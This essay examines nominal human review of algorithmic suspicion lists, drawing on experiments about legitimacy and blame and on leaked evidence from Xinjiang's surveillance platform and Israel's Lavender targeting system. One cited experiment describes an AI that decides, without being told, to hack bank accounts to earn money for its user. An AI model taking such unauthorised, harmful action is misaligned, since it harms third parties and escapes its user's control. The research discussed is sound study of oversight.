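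Horvath and colleagues also expected human involvement to make people more forgiving of an inaccurate or expensive system, but found little evidence that it did. This result can be compatible with the American finding that oversight makes up for errors. People might dislike errors just as much when a human is involved and still rate the system more favorably for having one.

These results suggest that human sign-off adds less legitimacy than critics tend to assume. A ministry might gain at least as much acceptance by showing that its list is accurate or by letting people appeal. But it can add an analyst without revealing anything, whereas an appeal would require it to tell the teacher that she is on the list. The ministry can also simply claim that a secret list is highly accurate, because the public can't check.

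### When people know that the reviewer usually follows the machine

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (2023) comes closest to testing openly disclosed nominal review. In the study, 1,598 Americans each read about one of four procedures in three settings: predicting where violent crime will occur, admitting pupils to a school and choosing where to settle refugees. They rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7.

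In one version, an algorithm assessed the case first, but an official always analysed it before deciding. In another, the official usually relied on the algorithm and sometimes analysed the case. The official had the final say in both versions. The remaining participants read about either an official working without an algorithm or an algorithm that nobody could overrule.

| Procedure | All three settings | Policing only |
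|---|---|---|
| **Official always analyses the case, with an algorithm** | 5.20 | 5.02 |
| **Official decides without an algorithm** | 4.89 | 4.51 |
| **Official usually follows the algorithm** | 4.84 | 4.74 |
| **Algorithm decides alone** | 4.64 | 4.50 |

Participants responded to how much work the official did. Adding an official who analysed every case raised the algorithm's rating by 0.56 points, but adding one who usually deferred to the algorithm raised it by only 0.20. Disclosing that the review was cursory therefore removed nearly two-thirds of the benefit. This gives an agency with cursory review an incentive to describe it as thorough.

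But participants still rated thin review about as fair as a decision made entirely by a human, perhaps partly because they expected the algorithm to be accurate. When Hermstrüwer and Langenbach accounted for how accurate people thought each procedure was, thin review seemed slightly less fair than a human decision, though the evidence for this was weak. People may be willing to let an official defer to an algorithm they believe is accurate. They might have been less willing if the vignette had said that 92 of every 100 flags were false, as in the earlier example of a ministry screening a million people.

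The result for policing is less certain. Thin review scored 0.24 points higher than the algorithm alone, but this difference could be due to chance. With about 400 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.3 or more, so it can't rule out a modest benefit.

Even the limited review in this experiment was better than the ministry's, because the official could examine any case in depth and sometimes did. The ministry's analyst has only a summary and must explain any disagreement with it. The policing vignette was also about where to send patrols, which affects a neighbourhood, while a suspicion list singles out individuals.

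### When the human is a police officer

Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial fairness?*, compared decisions about places with decisions about individuals. In their experiment, 642 people in Britain read about either an inspector deciding whether to send more officers to a crime hotspot or a sergeant deciding whether to stop and search some men. The officer used either personal knowledge and experience or a new algorithm. In some versions the decision succeeded, reducing crime or turning up suspicious items, and in others it achieved nothing.

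For the hotspot, people trusted the decision much more when the inspector relied on experience. The average trust score was 0.19 with experience and −0.41 with the algorithm, on a scale where zero is the overall average and most scores fall within about one point of it. For the search, the scores were almost the same, at 0.12 and 0.10. Participants also considered the search slightly fairer when the sergeant used the algorithm. According to the paper's abstract, people see algorithmic decisions as less fair, but the difference in fairness over both scenarios combined was not statistically significant.

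An officer made the final decision in every version of the experiment, so it can't show how people would react to a search ordered by software alone. It does show that an officer acting on an algorithm's advice can seem as trustworthy as one relying on experience, at least when the decision concerns individuals. The border officer who stops the teacher might therefore lose no trust by acting on an algorithm's flag.

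A successful outcome increased trust in every version and, among people who had read about the algorithm, also increased support for police use of algorithms in general. An agency with a secret list can take advantage of this by announcing that it caught a bomber and not disclosing that the list also included teachers.

Hobson and colleagues suggest that people accepted the algorithm in the search because they knew about racial bias in British stop and search. But about 80 per cent of the participants were white, so the study provides little evidence of how the people police search most often would react. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach offer a similar explanation for why an officer deciding alone scored no higher than an algorithm in their policing results. They cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred traffic cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture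 suggesting that the local force had too few Black officers.

Respondents in the first study may not have pictured a police officer as the overseer, because Waldman and Martin described the overseer as a professional whom the organisation had hired. That could explain why oversight added 17 points to police patrols despite these doubts about the police. A ministry could get a better reaction by calling its employee an "independent specialist" than an intelligence analyst.

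### China's Health Code

During the COVID-19 pandemic, China used a phone-based system called Health Code to decide who could move freely and who had to quarantine. It combined an algorithm's estimate of a person's risk with decisions by officials. *Power in the Loop* (2026), a conference paper, reports a survey experiment in which people evaluated a quarantine decision when they were confident they posed no risk. The decision came either from a big-data model alone or from an algorithmic process that involved a human.

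Human involvement made people less likely to call the decision reasonable, even after accounting for their trust in the local and central governments. Ethnic minorities, women and people with a rural *hukou* (the household registration that affects access to public services) were especially likely to see full automation as more legitimate. Communist Party members were more likely than others to favour human involvement.

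The paper's explanation is that disadvantaged people expect officials to discriminate against them, while Party members have connections that make an official's discretion useful. The political scientist Patricia Thornton describes a case that would justify such fears, because the danger came from people who could change the system's output. In June 2022, residents of Zhengzhou reported that their codes had changed for no medical reason, which confirmed suspicions that local authorities could use the system to suppress dissent. One resident, whose code was wrong for three days, filed a petition against the provincial health committee, and the city's disciplinary body later removed an official from office.

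A nominal reviewer has much less opportunity to abuse the system in this way because he changes almost nothing. The Chinese respondents may therefore have objected to officials with real power, in which case we don't know how they felt about nominal reviewers. Someone who expects officials to discriminate might even find a nominal reviewer reassuring. A government whose officials are unpopular could also gain by presenting a list as the work of a neutral machine while officials quietly added names, which critics would miss if they looked only for fake human review.

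Another possible explanation has nothing to do with authoritarian government. Respondents were judging a mistake that affected them personally, whereas most of the other experiments described a system in general or a decision about somebody else. A machine that quarantines a healthy person has made an error, but an official who approves the quarantine also seems careless or malicious. The American respondents who punished people more than programs for the same error rate may have reacted similarly. Asking the Chinese study's question in a democracy would help separate the two explanations.

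Merely mentioning a machine might also have made people judge officials more harshly. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports research in which people judged human decision-makers more severely after thinking about AI decisions.

The paper's abstract omits the number of respondents, the size of the effects and the wording of the questions. It also leaves unclear whether respondents were randomly assigned to the versions they saw, and whether they were asked about discrimination directly. It defines legitimacy by people's willingness to express discontent, but its main result concerns whether they called the decision reasonable. Those two measures can differ in a country where complaining about officials is risky. Still, fear of criticising officials should have led respondents to rate human decisions as more acceptable,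 and the study found the opposite.

### An experiment on empty review

No published experiment appears to tell respondents plainly that a reviewer approves almost everything without seeing the evidence. A simple one could describe the ministry's list in four ways and show each respondent only one:

| Version | What respondents read about the analyst |
|---|---|
| **No review** | Nobody checks the names |
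| **Unexplained sign-off** | An analyst approves every name before it goes on the list |
| **Empty sign-off** | The same, but he spends eleven seconds on each, never sees the message and rejects 1 in 100 |
| **Real review** | He reads each message, takes as long as he needs and can freely reject it |

If the unexplained sign-off scored about as high as real review, and the empty sign-off about as low as no review, the ministry's legitimacy would depend on people assuming that the analyst did his job. If the empty sign-off still scored higher than no review, people would seem to value a human presence for its own sake. The empty sign-off might also score lowest, because people could resent a pretence more than open automation, and then exposing nominal review could seriously harm the ministry.

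Half the respondents should also learn how many people on the final list are innocent, with the same number in every version. If the unexplained sign-off lost its advantage among these respondents, people probably preferred it only because they expected the reviewer to remove mistakes.

The experiment would have to be large. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found a difference of 0.20 points between thin review and full automation, and assumed in their calculations that individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.55. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual 5 per cent significance level, with one rating per person, each group would need about

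*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.55² ÷ 0.20² ≈ 940 people.

Four versions would therefore take nearly 3,800 people, and twice as many if the researchers wanted equally precise answers from respondents who are told the number of innocent people and those who are not. They should recruit many respondents from groups that the list is likely to target, and vary whether the analyst works for the ministry or for an independent body. They could ask about fairness, and also whether people would sign a petition against the list or support adding a new category of suspect to it.

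Researchers could run a similar experiment with border officers instead of the public, since the officers receive the note saying that an analyst has assessed the teacher's case. They could give the officers invented files, add the note to half of them at random, and count how often the officers asked to see the original message before deciding whether to hold the person.

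## Experiments on who is blamed when a reviewed decision goes wrong

An official whose sign-off makes a suspicion list look legitimate is also an obvious person to blame when the list turns out to be wrong. Elish based the idea of the moral crumple zone on famous accidents such as Three Mile Island, which can't be rerun under different conditions. Experimenters can instead invent cases, describe the same mistake in several versions that change who or what was involved, and ask people how much blame each party deserves.

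The idea of a crumple zone runs together three questions:

1. Does the human get more blame than the machine?
2. Does the human get more blame than he would without a machine?
3. Do the leaders and suppliers who chose the machine get less blame?

The answers can differ. Suppose people rated the blame for the schoolteacher's false entry from 0 to 100 and gave these invented scores:

| | Analyst | Software | Head of the unit |
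|---|---|---|---|
| **Analyst works without software** | 70 | – | 60 |
| **Analyst approves the software's flags** | 60 | 40 | 30 |

The analyst gets more blame than the software, but less than he did before the ministry bought it. The head of the unit benefits most. The blame she receives matters more than the blame he receives, because critics of nominal review say it protects the people who set the system up. Most experiments don't measure blame for anyone in her position.

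### When the human and the machine both fail

Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, ran five studies in which people read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. In most versions the car had two drivers. One drove while the other watched and could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated each driver separately, on 100-point scales, for blame and for causing the death.

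When both drivers made a mistake, the human scored about 17 points higher than the machine in each of the first two studies. The gap shrank to 11 points when the story looked like a real newspaper article, and to 2.6 points when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read articles of the same kind. That very small gap is probably the best guide to public opinion.

When only one driver made a mistake, people mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In the first study, the driver at fault scored 64 points higher than the other.

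If the analyst approves the flag on the teacher, he and the model are both wrong, and people may put some of the blame on the model. If he rejects a flag on a real bomber, the model was right and he alone is at fault. The regression estimates from the first study imply a score of about 76 for a human monitor who failed to correct the machine and 85 for one who wrongly overrode it. Part of the difference may be because the second monitor steered into the pedestrian, while the first only failed to act.

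Blame also depends on who chose the harmful act. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), an AI system hacked into bank accounts to make money for its user. When the user had ordered the hacking, his blame score was 87 and the AI's was 47. When he had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack, his score was 50 and the AI's was 74.

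The analyst didn't choose the teacher's name, so people who knew how the system worked might blame the model more than him. But he approved the name, whereas the user who asked for money never approved the hacking. Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a person decided to hack the banks. That person scored 94, 20 points more than the AI had scored for doing the same thing.

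### Alone, with a colleague or with a machine

Whether working with a machine increases the blame a reviewer receives depends partly on what the machine replaces. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compared people who worked with an AI system to people who worked with a human colleague. Its 1,801 participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had mishandled loan applications, for example by discriminating against some applicants. The story did not indicate which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two members with a slider, so assigning more to one meant assigning less to the other.

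| Whom participants rated | Human's share with an AI partner | Human's share with a human partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Study 1: themselves** | 48 | 41 |
| **Study 2: an employee, serious error** | 65 | 51 |
| **Study 2: an employee, minor error** | 65 | 54 |
| **Study 3: themselves** | 59 | 48 |
| **Study 4: another person** | 64 | 55 |
| **Study 4: themselves** | 56 | 45 |

Nyilasy and colleagues report that the human's share of the responsibility was 7 to 14 points higher with an AI partner. The largest difference was probably 13, because the paper gives two figures for one average and only the lower one fits its other results. The increase is striking when participants rated themselves, since people usually try to shift blame. But in the first study, participants still gave the AI slightly more than half of the responsibility.

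The slider measures each party's share of the blame, not the total amount. Suppose people think a team of two humans deserves 100 units of blame for a mistake, but a team of a human and a machine deserves only 80. An employee who gets 65 per cent of the blame when working with a machine receives 52 units, almost the same as he would with a human partner. The results could therefore mean that people blame the human more, or only that they are reluctant to blame a machine.

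Participants saw the human as freer to decide than the AI, and this perception statistically accounted for a little under half of the difference in the second study. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect might reverse if people read that procedures tightly constrained the human. The analyst might therefore get less blame if the public learned about his eleven seconds and the message he never saw, which gives his employer a reason to keep those details quiet.

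*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) compared an official who used an algorithm with one who decided alone. In the scenario, a judge gives a repeat drunk driver probation, and the driver then kills a pedestrian. The judge either had no advice, followed an algorithm that recommended probation, or overruled one that recommended prison. In other versions, the advice came from a probation officer, or from both an officer and an algorithm.

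In a study of 2,765 Americans, participants gave a judge who followed an algorithm's advice about 9 points more blame on a 100-point scale than a judge who decided alone. They gave a judge who overruled the algorithm about 6 points more than the judge who decided alone. Blame didn't differ significantly between these two judges, or between them and judges who had a probation officer's advice. Participants also blamed the algorithm, but this didn't reduce the blame they gave the judge. In a second study of 1,423 people, neither judge received significantly more or less blame than the one who decided alone.

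The algorithm therefore didn't protect the judge from blame and may have slightly increased it. Some respondents apparently thought the judge should have relied less on the software, though Ozer and colleagues warn that the evidence for this explanation is not very robust. A judge who overruled the algorithm received about a third more blame from respondents who trusted experts most than from those who trusted experts least.

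Other research suggests the opposite. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) reports experiments on racially biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. People held the decision-maker less responsible when an AI had contributed, and the reduction was about the same when a human adviser had contributed instead. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, found that Americans blamed drone operators less for mistakes that killed civilians as the machine became more autonomous. Blaming operators less is reasonable if they have less control.

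These experiments give little reason to think that officials regularly get more blame when they work with a machine than when they decide alone. But Elish's claim is about blame out of proportion to control, so someone who lost most of his control but got the same blame would still fit it. The judge's case can't show this, because the judge kept full power to decide.

### Blame on the people in charge

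The car studies offer some evidence about companies, because participants in most of them rated either the car or the company that made it. In the second study, a fully automated car or its maker scored 76 for blame. The score fell to 59 when the car drove and a human monitor also failed to prevent the crash. Some of this reduction is fair, since two drivers had made a mistake instead of one, but a manufacturer would still benefit from having the monitor there.

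Awad and colleagues worry that juries would let manufacturers off too lightly and leave them with little reason to improve their cars. As a precedent, they cite the years before the 1960s, when American courts rarely held carmakers liable for crash injuries because people attributed crashes to bad driving. Manufacturers improved their designs only after new laws required cars to protect their occupants.

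The closest test of whether a leader can avoid blame by acting through a powerless subordinate did not involve AI. In *Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary*, one participant could allocate money directly or make an intermediary do it, even when delegating ruled out a fair result. Those who acted selfishly through an intermediary received less punishment and earned more than those who did so directly, while the intermediary received more punishment. An earlier paper, *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2008), also found that delegating an unfair choice shifted responsibility, and that people delegated partly for this reason.

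If a machine can take some of the blame for a decision, a leader may not need a subordinate to take it. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested this with real money and 149 participants at a German university. Participants solved logic puzzles, then chose whether to base another person's pay on their own answers or on a delegate's. The delegate was either another participant or an algorithm with a similar error rate. The person affected could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4.

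When the result was bad, choosers who had relied on their own answers received an average bonus of €0.85, and those who had delegated to the algorithm received €1.30. When the choice was between their own answers and another person's, the corresponding averages were €0.73 and €0.83, which is almost no difference. The people affected were therefore fairly generous even after a failure, and delegating to the algorithm increased the bonus by only €0.44. Feier and colleagues tested the effect of each kind of delegation separately but didn't test whether the two effects differed, so the evidence that delegating to a machine protects choosers from blame better than delegating to a person is weaker than it seems. Participants also didn't delegate significantly more often to the algorithm than to a person.

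The head of the unit resembles those choosers because she relied on software for a decision that affects someone else. But the experiment had no equivalent of the analyst, so it can't show whether adding him would protect her further.

Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, asked directly about a senior officer, which is closer to the situation in a security agency. Their 307 participants in the United States, Japan and Germany read about General Smith, who sends an aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot, either an experienced human or an AI system that can make its own decisions, instead bombs surrendering soldiers. Participants rated the moral responsibility of both the pilot and the general.

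Kneer and Christen conclude that people are quite willing to hold autonomous systems responsible and partly excuse the humans who interact with them. The second finding appears to concern the general, since he is the only human decision-maker in the AI version. If so, people can hold a commander less responsible even when there is no junior officer to blame instead. A version in which a lieutenant quickly approved each of the AI's targets would test how nominal review affects the responsibility people assign to each officer.

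The chapter *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) compares military AI to a "moral car wash" that lets leaders feel that violence was technically authorised and not their own. It argues that any accountability gap comes from institutions' deliberate or negligent choices, not from the technology. The ministry could avoid such a gap by naming the person accountable for the threshold of 80.

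### Blame that nobody can collect

People sometimes blame a machine even though it can't pay damages or be fired. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault for harms involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping call and the loss of a company's data. Thirty-six per cent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told all the participants that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the company that deployed the system, the user and the victim.

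Three jurors first divided the blame for a leaked manuscript in the same way, with 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One then moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another split it among the other three in proportion to their existing shares, leaving the victim with 12 per cent, the company with 47 and the user with 41. The third gave the victim 25 per cent, the company 30 and the user 45, which lowered the company's share by 10 percentage points.

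In 73 per cent of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, they shifted some of its share to the user or the victim. That figure assumes that the company should absorb the AI's entire share. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for proportional rescaling, the figure fell to 27 per cent. The second measure is fairer, but no comparison group answered twice without the instruction, so some jurors may just have changed their minds. The researchers had also written two of the four stories so that the company had no causal role, although most of the jurors' blame for the AI came in the other two.

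The result suggests that blaming a machine doesn't reliably lead to blaming its owner. It also raises the possibility that the victim takes the blame, which the crumple zone idea leaves out. If the teacher's case became public, someone would probably say she shouldn't have joked about blowing the roof off.

People may blame the user of an AI less when they are also told about its supplier. When Carro and Lagnado added to their story a developer who had released the AI without security tests, participants judged the user less harshly but didn't change their view of the AI. That developer was plainly negligent, so the user's blame might not fall as much if the supplier had recommended a threshold after a proper trial.

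### What reviewers expect

Reviewers act on the blame they expect, even if the public would assign it differently. Ozer and colleagues cite Alex Albright's finding that Kentucky judges were about 50 per cent more likely to grant lenient bail in borderline cases when a risk tool recommended it. Albright suggests that the judges expected some of the blame to fall on the recommendation if they were wrong. The experiments with the drunk driver imply that the judges were mistaken about this, but their expectation still affected who stayed in jail. Ozer and colleagues also mention a school therapist who said he would be unlikely to go against an AI's warning that a pupil might be suicidal, because he could be held liable.

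An analyst can find it safer to approve a flag even if he doesn't think people punish disagreement with a machine more harshly. The earlier tool's flags are correct about 8 per cent of the time. If one real threat in 100 leads to an attack and one false entry in 10,000 ever comes to light, each flag he rejects carries about a 0.08 per cent chance of a public disaster with his name on the file. Each one he approves carries about a 0.009 per cent chance of an embarrassing discovery. Rejecting a flag is therefore about nine times as risky for him, even if both mistakes bring the same blame. Both rates are invented, but secrecy always lowers the rate at which false entries come to light.

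A reviewer who follows the machine's suggestion may also feel that the result isn't his doing. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Six possible actions appeared each time, and a support system let participants choose from six, four, two or one of them. Participants could also reject every option. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did.

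Participants with only one action to choose from felt less morally responsible for the crash than the others. Cutting the choice from six actions to two made no detectable difference to how responsible participants felt. Like the analyst, people with one action could only accept or refuse the machine's proposal, and they refused about 3 per cent of the time. They had little reason to refuse more often, because the proposal had been right in all nine earlier emergencies.

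These overseers felt less responsible, but they didn't rate the developer's responsibility any higher than other participants did. This fits Green's point that automation can weaken operators' sense of moral agency. But Faas and colleagues measured only what overseers felt, and an inquiry could still hold them fully responsible.

### Anonymous reviewers and known punishments

In almost all of these experiments, participants knew that something had gone wrong and who had been involved. When a list is secret, the public knows neither. Only an analyst's supervisors, internal inspectors and, after an attack, a committee of inquiry can blame him, and none of the experiments recruited such people. Inspectors may judge an analyst's control over a decision more accurately than a stranger reading a short story does, but they may also work for the person who chose the software.

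Most false entries probably lead to no blame for anyone, which can happen without automation. *Countering the humans vs AWS narrative and the inevitable accountability gaps* (2025), a reply in a debate about autonomous weapons, points out that an accountability gap for mistakes in war already exists when humans make the decisions. American officials have repeatedly described civilian deaths from drone strikes as tragic mistakes, which spares both operators and commanders from blame.

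In most real cases where operators took the blame, the harm was publicly visible. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, and argues that putting a "human in the loop" of an AI system similarly shifts liability to its users. A county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal charges, while the press focused on the distracted backup driver. After the false facial recognition match in Detroit, punishment reached one level above the reviewer, but apparently not the people who had kept the software in use.

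Blame can instead fall on leaders or on a machine once outsiders know how a decision was made. When Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, executives faced more blame than the mechanics who had followed orders, according to Nyilasy and colleagues. Awad and colleagues mention a case in which a judge released someone with the help of a risk tool and that person then committed a crime. Public attention turned to the algorithm rather than the judge.

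None of these cases involves an analyst who approved a harmless person's name for a secret list. The closest is the removal of an official in Zhengzhou over the altered health codes, but officials there apparently had real power over the codes and weren't just approving a machine's output. Residents could also see their codes on their own phones, so they knew at once that something was wrong.

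## Leaked documents and insider testimony from Xinjiang and Gaza

Two real systems resemble the schoolteacher's case more closely than any of the experiments do. In Xinjiang, a region of north-western China, police software flagged members of Muslim minorities and officials decided which of them to detain. In Gaza, according to Israeli intelligence officers, a program called Lavender marked people as militants and officers approved them as targets for bombing. Most of what outsiders know about how the reviewers worked comes from leaked documents and from people who spoke anonymously to journalists.

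### One week in southern Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform is one of the main systems that Chinese authorities use for mass surveillance in Xinjiang. Police and other officials connect to it through a mobile app. Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse engineered the app and published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression*.

The best evidence of what officials did with the platform's flags is a government bulletin dated 25 June 2017. It belongs to the China Cables, a set of secret documents leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, or ICIJ. According to The Irish Times' *China Cables*, the platform had flagged 24,412 "suspicious" people in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang over the previous six days. Officials then carried out "verification work", with these results:

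| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Detained** | 706 | 3% |
| **Sent to "education and training"** | 15,683 | 64% |
| **Neither** | 8,023 | 33% |

"Education and training" meant internment in a camp. The totals for detention and internment add up to about two-thirds of the people the algorithms flagged, although The Irish Times concludes that officials thought almost everyone flagged should be detained or interned. The other third may have included people whom officials cleared, hadn't found yet or put under a lighter form of control. If officials hadn't found many of them, they approved detention or internment for more than 67 per cent of the people they examined.

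Even a rejection rate of one in three wouldn't make this a working safeguard. If one flagged person in ten really was planning violence, which is probably an overestimate, officials would still have detained or interned more than 13,900 harmless people in six days.

Calculating how long officials spent on each person would require knowing how many of them shared the work. The totals also can't show how free those officials were to clear someone. If superiors punished only wrongful releases, an official had the same reason to approve as the ministry's analyst. If superiors instead set a quota for detainees, detentions would stay near that number even in weeks when the platform flagged far fewer people. One bulletin covers only one week, so it can't show such a pattern.

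### Ms. T's four phone calls

A second leak shows what verification could involve in a single case. In 2020, Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, gave Human Rights Watch a spreadsheet that an anonymous source in Xinjiang had supplied in late 2018. The spreadsheet, titled "List of IJOP Trainees" (IJOP is the platform's initials), named more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture (Human Rights Watch, 2020).

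One of them was a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T. IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, published the details of her case. The platform had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries" because she received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. The entry gave the length of the calls to the second. Human Rights Watch rang the number and reached Ms. T's sister, who said that police had interrogated Ms. T around the date of her recorded detention and had asked specifically about the sister because she lives abroad. The sister has had no direct contact with her family in Xinjiang since, but she heard through an intermediary that Ms. T was working in a factory five days a week and could go home only at weekends.

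These police officers did more than the ministry's analyst does. They questioned Ms. T face to face and seem to have known that the suspicious caller was her sister. This didn't help her, because the flag was accurate. Someone abroad had called her four times, and the authorities had decided that such calls were suspicious. A careful official who checked every detail would have confirmed the flag. Her case fits Green's warning that good review can't fix a system that is unjust when it works as intended.

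Another leaked file suggests that officials in Xinjiang sometimes thought carefully about their decisions. *The Karakax List* (Zenz, 2020) analyses a 137-page document from a county in Hotan prefecture that contains personal details of more than 3,000 Uyghurs and the reasons for interning 311 people. Zenz considers the document the strongest evidence up to that time that Beijing was punishing ordinary religious practice. Requiring written reasons is meant to prevent rubber-stamping, but here it produced a better record of the persecution without reducing it.

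### Whom the checks in Xinjiang were for

Article 37 of China's constitution allows police to arrest someone only with the approval of a prosecutor or a court. Human Rights Watch found no sign that either took part in the Xinjiang detentions. Police and other administrative officials alone decided whom to detain, and the detainees had no lawyer, no contact with their families and no chance to dispute the suspicion at a trial.

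The authorities did without a prosecutor's signature, which fits poorly with the theory that states add human review to make automated repression look lawful. If appearances had mattered much to them, a signature would have been the obvious choice, and it would probably have been easy to get in a country without independent courts.

A researcher at Human Rights Watch describes the platform as a pseudo-scientific cover for mass repression. On this view, the machine makes the officials look legitimate, whereas critics usually argue that the officials legitimise the machine. The Health Code survey gives the researcher's view some support, because ethnic minorities were especially likely to favour full automation, but it covered quarantine rather than detention.

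When ICIJ asked about the leaked documents, the Chinese government recommended seven of its white papers on the "vocational education and training centres". It was defending the purpose of the camps, which it could do without explaining how officials chose the people inside them.

The verification may have been meant for the bureaucracy itself. The bulletin was secret, so its totals couldn't have reassured the public, but senior officials could see from them exactly how many people their subordinates had dealt with. A county that cleared too many people would stand out. Sign-off would then be a way to make local officials carry out a policy and prove that they had done it. This is an inference from one bulletin, and the verification may simply have been needed to find each person and confirm their identity. Reprimands sent to counties with low detention figures would be much better evidence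 that sign-off was used to discipline officials.

Detainees who couldn't dispute the suspicion against them couldn't prove it was wrong. There was therefore little occasion for anyone to take the blame for mistakes, and no need for a human reviewer to absorb it as a "moral crumple zone".

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Abraham (2024) published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to choose targets during the war in Gaza. The investigation, *‘Lavender’*, appeared in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call.

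According to the officers, Lavender rated almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It was trained on data about known militants to find people who resembled them. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and incriminating features such as being in a WhatsApp group with a militant or changing phones every few months.

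Before the war, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that a man was a senior commander, then find out where he lived and when he was at home. That was feasible for a few dozen names. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, so it needed tens of thousands of names. The commander's book had already described people as a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

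About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people marked by Lavender and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the program's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why someone was listed. The officers said Lavender marked up to 37,000 people at its peak, which would include 3,700 marked wrongly if the sample's 10 per cent error rate held.

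The sample was sensible, and several hundred cases are enough to estimate a list's accuracy to within a few percentage points. But it measured accuracy at only one threshold, and the threshold later changed. A senior officer called B. said that commanders constantly demanded more targets, and that on days without enough of them "we attacked at a lower threshold". The lower threshold added civil defence workers and police officers to the list. The 90 per cent figure did not apply to them, and the error rate among them was probably higher.

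The figure also depends on who counts as Hamas. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't regard as militants. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have marked some civilians as correctly identified.

### What the voice check could catch

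The officers said the army required only one check before it bombed the home of a supposed junior militant. Someone had to confirm that the target was a man, usually by listening to a voice. The military wings have no women, so a woman's voice meant the machine had made a mistake. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in a little over 200 hours.

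He may have been slightly too hard on himself. Checking for women may have saved a fair number of wives and daughters from being marked, though many of them presumably lived in houses that the army bombed anyway. But many errors arose because a militant had given his phone to someone else, and B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes involved a son, an older brother or "just a random man". A check for women would not catch those.

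Checking for a male voice did nothing to protect a man who had been wrongly marked. Software that recognises male voices could have replaced B. and produced nearly the same list, so the review was nominal, judged by how many entries the reviewer changes. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. A voice check doesn't correct either problem.

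By the officers' account, the limit on civilian deaths restrained the bombing in a way that approving a target's name never did. Approval depended on how many civilians would probably die, and the officers described a fixed allowance of up to 15 or 20 for each junior target. B. said that when the army cut the allowance to five, attacking became "really difficult", because a family at home was enough to rule out a strike. The army later raised the allowance again, and on this account commanders could change it overnight.

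One day, when the number of attacks had fallen, another officer added about 1,200 people to the system that tracked when targets came home. He did this on his own initiative and didn't need a superior's approval. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he said.

Not every source thought the arrangement was wrong. One argued that it made no sense to spend an intelligence officer's time on a junior militant, and that in wartime the army had to accept the machine's errors. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". This is a real argument for automation, since an angry reviewer with an hour to spare might well have approved more names. But B. also said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this "made it easier".

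The protocol also gave officers and commanders an excuse for errors before they happened. One source said that the army treated mistakes "statistically", and that even an officer who was unsure about a particular man knew the machine was usually right. The military says it investigates "exceptional incidents", but a mistake within the expected 10 per cent error rate isn't exceptional. An officer who approved the wrong man had followed the rules, so there was nothing to discipline him for, and the commanders who had accepted the error rate could attribute it to the software.

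### The military's reply

The Israeli military rejects most of this. It set out its position in a statement to the Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The two accounts differ on almost every point that matters:

| | The six officers | The Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| **What Lavender is** | A program that rates how likely people are to be militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence |
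| **The names it produces** | Targets that officers had to treat almost as an order | Not a list of confirmed operatives who may be attacked |
| **The human check** | About 20 seconds, to establish that the target is male | An independent examination by an analyst |
| **Civilian deaths** | A fixed allowance for junior targets | An individual assessment for each target |

Much of the statement concerns rules. Analysts "must conduct independent examinations" under the military's directives, and its procedures "require" an individual assessment. Both claims could be true even if officers spent 20 seconds on each name. The statement doesn't give the average review time or the share of names that analysts reject, the two figures that would most directly address the officers' testimony.

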